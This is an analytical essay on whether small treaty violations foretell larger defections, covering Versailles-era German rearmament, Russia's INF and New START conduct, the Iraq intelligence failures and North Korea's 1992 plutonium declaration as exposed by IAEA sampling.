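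Even without Hitler, the treaty might not have survived. Most Germans thought it unjust. Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister for six years, knew about many of the violations and approved of them, and production of banned arms was already accelerating after the inspectors left. Even Britain and France proposed replacing the military clauses with equal limits for everyone in February 1935, a month before Hitler's announcement. A more moderate German government might have negotiated an end to the restrictions. On this view, the breaches reflected a lasting rejection of the treaty but added little evidence of it, because Germans of nearly every party were already rejecting the treaty openly.

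The violations were a better guide to how fast Germany could rearm than to whether it would. Hitler inherited a working General Staff, experienced pilots, tested designs and an army that its commanders had trained as a core for later expansion. These preparations shortened the delay between a decision to rearm and a usable army, but they had not made Germany strong by 1936. NIPP reports that historians agree French or British troops could quickly have forced the Germans out of the Rhineland. A government with purely defensive aims might have made many of the same preparations, and German officials said they feared an attack by Poland.

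### How two legal tests could hide an illegal missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges starting at 500 kilometres, but it did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft. Engineers often test those missiles from land, so the treaty allowed such tests from a fixed launcher used only for testing. Russia exploited this exception, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 press statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

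Russia first tested the 9M729 cruise missile at ranges well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal if the missile were meant for a ship. It then tested the same missile at ranges under 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. Neither kind of test looked like a violation, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly to a banned range from a vehicle on land. Coats thought Russia expected its work on similar, permitted missiles at the same site to disguise the violation.

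The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, however far it flew in a test, so the short flights from the mobile launcher did not make the missile legal. The American case therefore depended on showing that the fixed and mobile launchers had fired the same missile. Russia apparently maintained that they had not. Podvig and Woolf believe the American evidence was convincing, but Washington shared it only with some NATO allies, not with Russia or the public.

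### A clean record during a violation

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the fullest chronology. The table combines it with Coats's statement and Ford's review of the annual American compliance reports.

| Date | Russian programme | What Washington knew or said |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Secret development probably begins | No public accusation |
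| 2008 | Flight tests begin | Officials see a cruise missile but do not know that it is for use on land |
| 2010 to 2013 | Tests continue | Compliance reports say no INF issues have arisen; officials tell Congress of concerns in late 2011 and Moscow in May 2013 |
| July 2014 | Tests continue | First public accusation |
| December 2016 | Deployment begins | A senior general confirms it to Congress in March 2017 |
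| Late 2018 | Several battalions have the missile | Washington explains the tests and declares a material breach |
| August 2019 | Missile remains in service | American withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

Some members of Congress suspected the Obama administration of keeping quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that Washington had needed later tests to learn that the missile was meant to be launched from the ground. Since Russia had designed the tests to cause this confusion, her explanation is plausible for the early years. It is less convincing for the last clean report, which appeared after officials had told Congress of their concerns, although they may have wanted a firm conclusion before accusing Russia.

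The INF case gives little support to the idea that small violations come before large ones. Moscow and Washington had settled the procedural disputes of 1988 to 1990 long before the first flight of the 9M729. Inspections ended in May 2001, which left Russia few minor rules to break. The first breach the United States recorded after that was the major defection itself, which by then had been under way for at least six years.

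Russian complaints about the treaty gave more warning. According to later American reports, Russia was open by 2004 about wanting to end or change it. In 2007 the Russian official Sergei Ivanov told Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That same year Vladimir Putin threatened to leave over American plans for missile defences in Europe, and Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with the kinds of missiles it banned. None of these statements broke the treaty. But complaints are easy to make, and a government may threaten to leave a treaty simply to get better terms. An analyst who took the threats literally would have expected Russia to give notice and withdraw, which it never did.

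### Denials and the end of the treaty

For years Russian officials denied any violation and asked for details. Washington did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range.

Russia also countered that the United States had itself broken the treaty by using intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile defence tests, by arming drones, and by placing in Romania a type of launcher that can fire cruise missiles from ships. Coats called the accusations false, and American reviews found all three programmes legal. But Podvig and Woolf note that Russia had raised the first two complaints in 2000 and 2001, before it had a violation of its own to excuse.

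In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the Americans would show that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it. They demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and launchers. After more than 30 meetings, by the White House's count, the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February. President Trump had also objected that the treaty did not bind China.

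The United States, which had accused Russia of breaking the treaty, was the one to formally end it. Coats believed Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while quietly deploying its own missiles. The withdrawal removed that advantage, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (2020) objected that it also left Russia legally free to deploy as many missiles as it liked. The United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

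American officials gave the size of the Russian force in battalions and did not publish a missile count. They disagreed about the force's importance. Coats called it a direct threat to most of Europe, but Defense Secretary James Mattis had told the Senate in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

### Two treaties suspended in public

Russia treated the 1990 Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty differently. The treaty limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons across the continent. In 2007 Russia announced that it was suspending its obligations, which Ford says the treaty gave it no right to do, and in 2023 it formally withdrew. Because Russia no longer supplied data, other members lost the treaty's official count of its forces. American compliance reports through 2019 recorded where some of those forces were, including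 troops in Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine without those governments' consent.

Russia did not give up its limits on strategic nuclear weapons between 2007, when it suspended the CFE Treaty, and 2014. It signed New START in 2010, while it was testing the 9M729. The suspension can still look like a warning in hindsight, because Russia went to war with Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

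Even the good record on strategic arms partly depends on what officials chose to call a violation. The first START treaty forbade adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have. The United States chose not to object, though a more hostile American government could have cited the missile as evidence of cheating. The two sides agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell it from the old one.

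New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The breakdown began with inspections, which both sides paused in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. From 2022, Russia refused to let them restart. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data, but said it would keep to the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

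Satellites can probably check the limits on missiles, bombers and launchers, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *After New START*, but warheads are harder to count. Under the treaty, Russian officers had to declare how many warheads each missile at a base carried. American inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, up to ten times a year. The sample was small, but each inspection could expose a false declaration.

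The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers 2024, the second year of the suspension. The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". It judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, but it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

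The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia has 1,718 deployed warheads. The federation counts the weapons stored at bomber bases, while New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, so the estimate does not show whether Russia has exceeded the treaty's limit.

Russia offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States had given no formal answer when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. An American official had meanwhile pointed out that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve. Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms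 Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Russia's refusal of inspections did not lead to a rapid build-up for at least the first two years. This is useful evidence because Russia was at war, relations with Washington were terrible, and the inspectors had gone. The evidence is limited, however, because Russia had a good reason for restraint: a large build-up would have given the United States a reason to deploy its reserve warheads. The treaty also expired before anyone could learn whether Russia would have kept the limits for longer.

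### Why hide one breach and announce another?

A secret violation is useful mainly while the other side continues to comply. Russia could have left the INF Treaty lawfully with six months' notice, but the United States would then have been free to build similar missiles. Announcing a suspension gives up this advantage but lets a state demand concessions for resuming compliance, which it cannot do while hiding a violation. Putin said that Russia would not resume New START unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Germany hid its rearmament while it was weak, announced it when Hitler judged that nobody would stop him, and then exaggerated its strength.

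Counting violations is an unreliable way to forecast defection, because it would have wrongly ranked New START's breaches as more serious than those of the INF Treaty. In 2012 the American compliance report listed no Russian problems under the INF Treaty, although Russia was secretly breaking its central ban. The report on New START for 2024 listed refused inspections, missing notifications, missing data and cancelled meetings, but found no large breach of the central limits.

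In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues more simply that America's adversaries ignore treaties when they become inconvenient. This rule fits Versailles and the INF Treaty fairly well, but it cannot be used to predict which limits a government will find inconvenient, and it does not take small breaches into account. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2020 that a country which cheats on some agreements will not necessarily cheat on all of them, and Russia's later conduct on warhead numbers mostly supports this.

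Michael Krepon guesses in Arms Control Wonk that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover what Mikhail Gorbachev had conceded in the INF Treaty, and that Putin agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former Soviet ambassador to Washington, wrote that the military often saw Gorbachev's sudden compromises as one-sided concessions. Giving up the SS-20 missiles in Asia was especially painful because they also helped defend against China and American bases there. The Soviet Union had destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

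If Krepon is right, the INF case resembles the German one in that an army gradually escaped a settlement it had never accepted. This would also help to explain why Russia treated New START better, since that treaty set the same ceilings for both countries. But no Russian documents confirm the conjecture, and resentment dating from 1987 does not explain why development began only in the mid-2000s. The reasons Russian officials gave, such as neighbouring countries' missiles and American defences in Europe, fit the timing better. Both explanations may be partly true, because a general staff that had always disliked the treaty would have been quick to argue that new threats had made it obsolete.

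## Why did Iraq's record mislead analysts twice?

Iraq passed its nuclear inspections in the 1980s while it was secretly working on a bomb, and it obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s after that work had stopped. Foreign analysts missed the real programme and, partly because of that mistake, later believed in one that did not exist.

### What inspectors checked before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. Thorne (1992) estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

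Most of the secret work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no authority to enter. Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that governments at the time expected NPT members to keep their promises, so they asked the IAEA to verify only the material and installations that each state declared. Baute says this let Iraq run a weapons programme undetected for a decade.

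*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, traces Iraq's nuclear programme to 1979, when Saddam Hussein came to power and told his scientists to explore nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981. According to the chapter, Saddam responded by giving the programme more money and hiding it better.

Iraqi scientists needed uranium enriched in uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. They tried several methods and made the most progress with electromagnetic separation. In this method, large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply. The United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it. The Iraqis first separated uranium isotopes this way in January 1986.

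Analysts should have learned very little from Iraq's clean inspection record. If 98 per cent of honest states and 95 per cent of states with secret work in undeclared buildings passed such inspections, a clean record would lower the estimated chance of a secret programme only from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent.

### A plan to use the declared fuel

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the supervisor of his weapons programmes, ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. Iraq's own enrichment plants were not ready, so its engineers planned to recover highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors checked under safeguards.

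Iraq might have carried out this breakout plan without committing any minor violation first. The first sign would have been missing fuel, and because inspectors came twice a year, they could have discovered the loss too late. The Gulf War interrupted the effort in January 1991. When inspectors returned that May, they found most of the safeguarded material, including irradiated fuel that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing.

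### The discoveries of 1991

UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Iraq's first declaration denied having any material usable in a nuclear weapon.

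The first inspection team found buildings that Iraqi workers had stripped of equipment and, in places, wrecked further after the bombing. At another site, Tarmiya, inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for what was supposedly a transformer factory. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied photographs of the buildings. Aerial pictures showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large buried discs, which were magnets for electromagnetic separation.

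A second team of inspectors tried to find the equipment in June. Guards at a military camp refused to let them in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. A later team seized documents in Baghdad that described work on the bomb itself.

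The IAEA's Board formally found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). The programme was already public by then, so the finding gave no warning, which matters when counting how often such findings preceded a bomb.

### Which warnings existed before the war?

Before 1991, Iraq committed small violations that inspectors did not detect. For example, it secretly made six grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon. If inspectors had found the plutonium in the 1980s, they would have had good reason to ask what else Iraq had failed to declare. Small violations might have revealed larger ones in Iraq if the inspection system had been able to detect the small ones.

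There were other signs of Iraq's intentions. In the 1970s Iraq had asked France for a type of reactor well suited to making weapons plutonium and Italy for a plant to extract it. Saddam said in a 1978 speech that the Arab nation should have the capability to build a bomb. During the 1980s weak export controls allowed Iraq to buy sensitive equipment abroad, and the press speculated about secret work. Baute believes that the IAEA would have known more about Iraq's intentions if it had analysed the many open sources and received information from other governments.

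But these signs were less clear at the time. Thorne recalls that the IAEA had no hard information before the war. Even Israeli intelligence, which had good reason to watch Iraq, heard of the secret enrichment work only in 1989. Defectors helped reveal the size of the programme only after the war.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq comes from the 2005 report of a presidential inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. It recounts that in November 1990 American agencies had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear programme, and so thought Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. That date may have been nearly right for the enrichment plants, since two researchers who studied the programme concluded that Iraq would probably have acquired a bomb in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. But the agencies badly misjudged the programme's size and the range of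 methods Iraq was trying.

The IAEA responded by changing its methods, which had their first test in North Korea. It began analysing tiny particles that inspectors wiped from surfaces, and from 1997 it asked states to accept an Additional Protocol that gave inspectors more information and access. American analysts mainly learned that Iraq was good at hiding things.

### How suspicion grew

For the next few years Iraqi officials usually denied an activity until inspectors had evidence of it, and then admitted it. American officials called this "cheat and retreat". Iraq also said it had secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991, but it could not prove how many.

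In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. A few weeks later Kamil fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraqi officials moved boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm and told the inspectors about them. The documents and new admissions showed that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspections. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. The table shows how the American judgement of Iraq's nuclear programme changed.

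| Date | American judgement |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Iraq is determined to rebuild its programme secretly but has not begun |
| October 1997 | There is no firm evidence of rebuilding; Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and that period may already have started |
| December 2000 | Iraq does not appear to have taken major steps |
| October 2002 | Iraq is rebuilding and will probably have a weapon this decade if nobody stops it, though probably not before 2007 |

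The last judgement, which most agencies supported with "moderate confidence", comes from a National Intelligence Estimate. The estimate also said that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making biological agents, and that it was making chemical weapons again and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement changed largely because of one attempted purchase. In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized en route. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Army specialists in conventional weapons added that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

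The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed. It thought the tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges and more likely meant for an 81-millimetre rocket. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The IAEA and the State Department's intelligence bureau also thought rockets were the more likely use.

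CIA officials told policymakers about the disagreement but stressed that everyone agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. This was true, but it was weak evidence that they were meant for centrifuges, because they matched a known rocket and so were much likelier to be for rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story. Iraq's statement should not have changed the assessment in either direction, because Iraq would have said the same thing whatever the tubes were for.

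The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited purchases of magnets and balancing machines, efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. None of this evidence was strong. The sources on the magnet purchases had linked them to missiles, and the agencies later withdrew the report about uranium from Niger because it relied on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding at most a limited effort.

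### What investigators found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the American-led invasion of March 2003 and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. It found no stockpile of biological agents, no mobile biological plants and no substantial stock of chemical weapons. The agencies had been right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit of 150 kilometres. Two types exceeded it by about 30 kilometres, which was a fairly small violation.

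The group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though the evidence was mixed. Iraq had demanded stricter tolerances than its rockets had previously needed, which analysts could reasonably find suspicious. But shortly before the war, it was accepting cruder tubes made in Iraq. Investigators heard that engineers had tightened the specifications partly because they feared their superiors and wanted to appear to be solving the rocket's accuracy problems.

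The Survey Group also found indications that Saddam remained interested in pursuing a nuclear programme after sanctions ended. The American agencies may therefore have been partly right about his hopes, but they were wrong about what his scientists were doing.

### Why did a disarmed government keep hiding things?

Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the Kuwait crisis, so the sanctions did enormous damage. The UN had tied their removal to disarmament, so if Iraq had no banned weapons, it seemed to have every reason to prove it. President George W. Bush later wondered why Saddam would have risked a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no weapons of mass destruction.

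Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that Saddam ordered the work to resume immediately after the Gulf War. Resolution 687 carried a threat of renewed force, and Saddam changed his mind. Kamil persuaded him to declare only what foreigners already knew about and to get rid of the rest. Iraqi security services burned weapons, blew them up or poured chemicals into the ground, and officials destroyed records that could have confirmed the disposal.

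*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes the problem Iraq faced. Revealing more would expose its earlier lies and make sanctions relief less likely, but revealing nothing would also keep the sanctions in place. Kamil warned in 1995 that admitting to biological weapons would lead inspectors to reopen every other file. He was largely right, because UNSCOM responded to that year's disclosures by investigating Iraq's concealment and asking to visit Saddam's palaces. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had tried to come clean after Kamil's defection.

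Iraqi leaders also doubted that honesty would be rewarded. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In 1998 Saddam complained to his advisers that they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, saying, "We have nothing; not even one screw." This private remark is better evidence than his public denials, though he may have wanted to mislead his advisers too.

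Many Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors without orders. In her 2023 lecture *Cheaters Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer describes ministers pleading for cooperation from staff, some of whom hid centrifuge designs and other papers in their gardens. Some hoped to sell them, and others were waiting for a new government. She found that some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said there were no weapons, and it would have been hard for a foreign analyst to be more certain of this than they were.

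*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that fear of further punishment explains Iraq's conduct better than the popular view that Saddam was bluffing to make Iran think he was still armed. Braut-Hegghammer notes that UN inspectors had suggested the bluff as early as 1992 and that investigators reached the same conclusion after the war, but the paper finds no new evidence for it in the Iraqi records. Fear also more easily explains Iraq's piecemeal admissions, since each one would have weakened a bluff. But Saddam could have had both motives at different times.

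### Where a reasonable inference went wrong

Robert Jervis studied the failure for the American government, and in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he defends the analysts more than most critics do. He thinks their inferences were not unreasonable and at several points explained the available information better than the alternatives that turned out to be true. The WMD Commission also accepts that Iraq's past use of chemical weapons, its lies and its missing records were good reasons to suspect it.

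The analysts greatly underestimated how often a frightened, divided and disarmed government would behave like one with weapons. To see how much this mattered, suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that Iraq had kept or given up its weapons. If a government hiding weapons would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time and a disarmed one only 10 per cent, obstruction would raise the chance of hidden weapons from 50 to 90 per cent. If a disarmed government in Iraq's position would obstruct 60 per cent of the time, the chance would rise only to 60 per cent.

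Analysts also missed a change in Iraq's motives. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the CIA judged in October 1991 that Iraq was defying the UN mainly to keep its options open, rather than to hide past offences. That judgement was reasonable so soon after Saddam had tried to restart the centrifuge work. By 1993, Obeidi thought the deceptions had become less a way to preserve the programme and more a reaction to foreign pressure. The two kinds of deception looked much the same from outside, and the CIA never seriously reconsidered its judgement.

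The WMD Commission found that analysts' initial suspicion had hardened into a presumption that Iraq had weapons. They began to demand proof that it did *not*, and they accepted poor evidence that it did. Nearly all their information on mobile biological plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Several articles in the president's daily briefings could repeat a single source's claims, so the articles appeared to confirm one another.

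Even attempts to comply could look like concealment. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about an intercepted order to remove any mention of "nerve agents" from military instructions. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later official study that found American intelligence had misunderstood the order, and that Iraqi commanders were trying to clear away traces of old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing to complain about. An army hiding nerve gas might have given the same order, so the intercept was weak evidence for either explanation.

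### When inspectors found nothing

Jervis criticises analysts for not asking what evidence they should have seen if their beliefs were right, and for ignoring what its absence could tell them. The missing evidence became especially important once inspectors returned in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no sign of renewed nuclear work.

How much this should have changed an analyst's estimate depends on how likely inspectors were to find a programme if one existed. In the table, an analyst starts out 80 per cent confident that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

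| Chance that inspectors would find a revived programme | Belief in the programme after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 29% |

An analyst who thinks Iraq can hide everything has no reason to change the estimate after an empty search, but no row in the table goes above 80 per cent. Such a search should never raise the estimate, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons as when weapons are hidden. Yet the WMD Commission reports that analysts took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its programmes.

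The mistake of the 1980s did most harm when analysts judged the clean inspections of 2003. Energy Department analysts who doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes had a nuclear purpose still worried about its other purchases, partly because the agencies had underestimated Iraq before. During 2002, analysts feared another surprise like that of 1991. But the earlier inspectors had visited only a few declared buildings at Tuwaitha, so their chance of finding the secret work was close to zero. In 2003, inspectors could go anywhere, knew the old programme in detail and could test surfaces for traces of uranium, so it made little sense to discount their clean result as heavily as the earlier one.

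The inspectors' results were weaker evidence about chemical and biological weapons. Making these weapons takes smaller buildings and less unusual equipment than enriching uranium, so inspectors could more easily miss it. Jervis (2017) points out in *The mother of all post-mortems* that further inspections could never have proved conclusively that Iraq had disarmed.

He finds it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence revised its estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was cooperating and inspectors were finding no weapons programmes. He tentatively suggests that American intelligence officers knew by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they said, and largely stopped doing serious work on the question. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Both could be right, because analysts might have failed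 to reopen a question that nobody in power was asking, even if nobody had ordered them to reach a particular answer.

### What a better estimate would have said

Jervis believes better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have fundamentally changed their conclusion. In October 2002 they could reasonably have said that Saddam probably still wanted nuclear weapons and had kept some of his scientists together. They should also have said that they had no direct evidence of renewed enrichment, and that the tubes matched a known rocket. On chemical and biological weapons, they needed to distinguish stocks that Iraq had failed to account for from those supported by reliable evidence.

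Analysts could also have listed what inspectors should expect to find if Iraq was enriching uranium, such as supplies of uranium, centrifuge parts or a building with enough power. Policymakers would then have known in advance which results should lower the estimate.

Jervis doubts that any estimate faithful to the evidence would have prevented the war. He also warns that people judge intelligence estimates by whether they prove correct. If the invading troops had found weapons, few would have complained that the agencies had sounded too sure.

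The IAEA, whose earlier inspections had missed the real programme, came closest to a good estimate. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that they needed more time to determine whether Iraq had tried to do so between 1998 and 2002.

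## What did North Korea's false declaration reveal?

In May 1992, IAEA inspectors took methods they had developed in Iraq to North Korea, which had just declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, about 1 per cent of the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. By July they had evidence that the declaration was false. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, which makes it the best example for people who take small discrepancies seriously.

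### An agreement nearly five years late

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after the Soviet Union promised to supply it with four nuclear power plants. It then had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. It did so in April 1992, nearly five years late by the calculation in Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

Part of the delay was the IAEA's fault. Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a book chapter by former American officials, recounts that the agency sent the wrong form of agreement. Nobody noticed until the end of the 18 months, when North Korea rejected it as an infringement of its sovereignty. The agency sent the right form and allowed another 18 months, which also passed without an agreement. The mistake therefore explains at most 18 months of the delay, leaving more than three years unexplained.

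North Korea also had a political explanation for not signing its safeguards agreement sooner. The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, and every year the two allies held a large military exercise, Team Spirit, which the North regarded as a rehearsal for invasion. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, and South Korea's president later said that none remained in his country. The allies then cancelled the 1992 exercise. The treaty did not let members make safeguards conditional on such concessions, but North Korea signed the agreement in January 1992, soon after the Americans made them.

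A less innocent explanation fits the same dates. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea started operating a 5-megawatt reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre in 1986 and began building a large plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel around 1987. American officials also had evidence of explosives tests there in the late 1980s, of the kind needed to design a plutonium bomb. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker writes in *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises* (2010) that North Korea had everything it needed to produce plutonium by the time it admitted inspectors.

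Lateness alone is weak evidence that a country is hiding something, because a country without reactors might neglect a safeguards agreement for years with nothing to hide. It was more worrying in North Korea, which was building a plutonium plant, yet Brookings describes American and IAEA officials as strikingly relaxed about it. North Korea had also broken some rules of an older, narrower safeguards agreement in the 1970s and 1980s, but UNIDIR notes that inspectors discovered this only in 1993.

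### What North Korea declared

Most of the May 1992 declaration was candid. The IAEA had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. North Korea now disclosed the 5-megawatt reactor, two much larger ones under construction, a fuel factory and the plutonium plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The building was 180 metres long and six storeys high. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, toured it that month and judged it 80 per cent complete. North Korea told the agency it could visit any site in the country, including undeclared ones.

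North Korea said it had used its reprocessing plant only once, in the spring of 1990, to process some damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor. Albright (1994) calculates in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that about 70 rods, out of roughly 8,000 in the reactor, would have contained 130 grams of plutonium. The operators recovered 90 grams and lost the rest in the waste and equipment. North Korea also admitted separating a few grams in another laboratory in 1975.

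Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled freshly purified plutonium. The North Koreans allowed this voluntarily. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA inspector recalls that the North Koreans had no idea how much the agency could learn from a smear, and "learned it with great anguish".

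This made the samples unusually good evidence, because a government is unlikely to clean up traces that it does not know anyone can read.

### How americium dates a separation

Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years, so nearly 5 per cent of it decays each year into americium-241, a different element. Chemists remove americium when they purify plutonium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate.

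Suppose a newly purified sample contains 1,000 atoms of plutonium-241.

| Years since purification | Plutonium-241 atoms left | Americium-241 atoms | Americium per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 952 | 48 | about 5 |
| 2 | 906 | 94 | about 10 |
| 3 | 862 | 138 | about 16 |

An analyst works backwards. If R is the number of americium atoms divided by the number of plutonium-241 atoms left, the age in years is

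t = 14 × log₂(1 + R)

For a sample with R = 0.104, this gives 14 × log₂(1.104), or about two years. (The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is very slow.)

If inspectors had found all three ratios in the summer of 1992, they would have dated the plutonium's separation to 1991, 1990 and 1989. A single separation in 1990 could not have produced this result, because all the residue would have been about two years old. The IAEA's actual samples pointed to separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991, according to Albright.

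Dirty equipment can complicate the method by mixing plutonium from different separations. An equal mixture of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium would look about two years old, so mixing could hide a separation or suggest a false date. But mixing residue from a single separation could not produce more than one age.

### Two gloves that did not fit

A second test compared the plutonium that North Korea presented with the traces left in the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that becomes plutonium-240. Chemical processing separates plutonium from other elements without changing the proportions of its isotopes, so the two samples should have matched, but they did not. The former inspector recalled Blix saying, "there are two gloves and they don't fit". Some of the waste apparently came from plutonium that the inspectors had not seen.

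The isotopes also indicated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or in a more intense part of it, than North Korea claimed, and the extra irradiation would have produced more plutonium.

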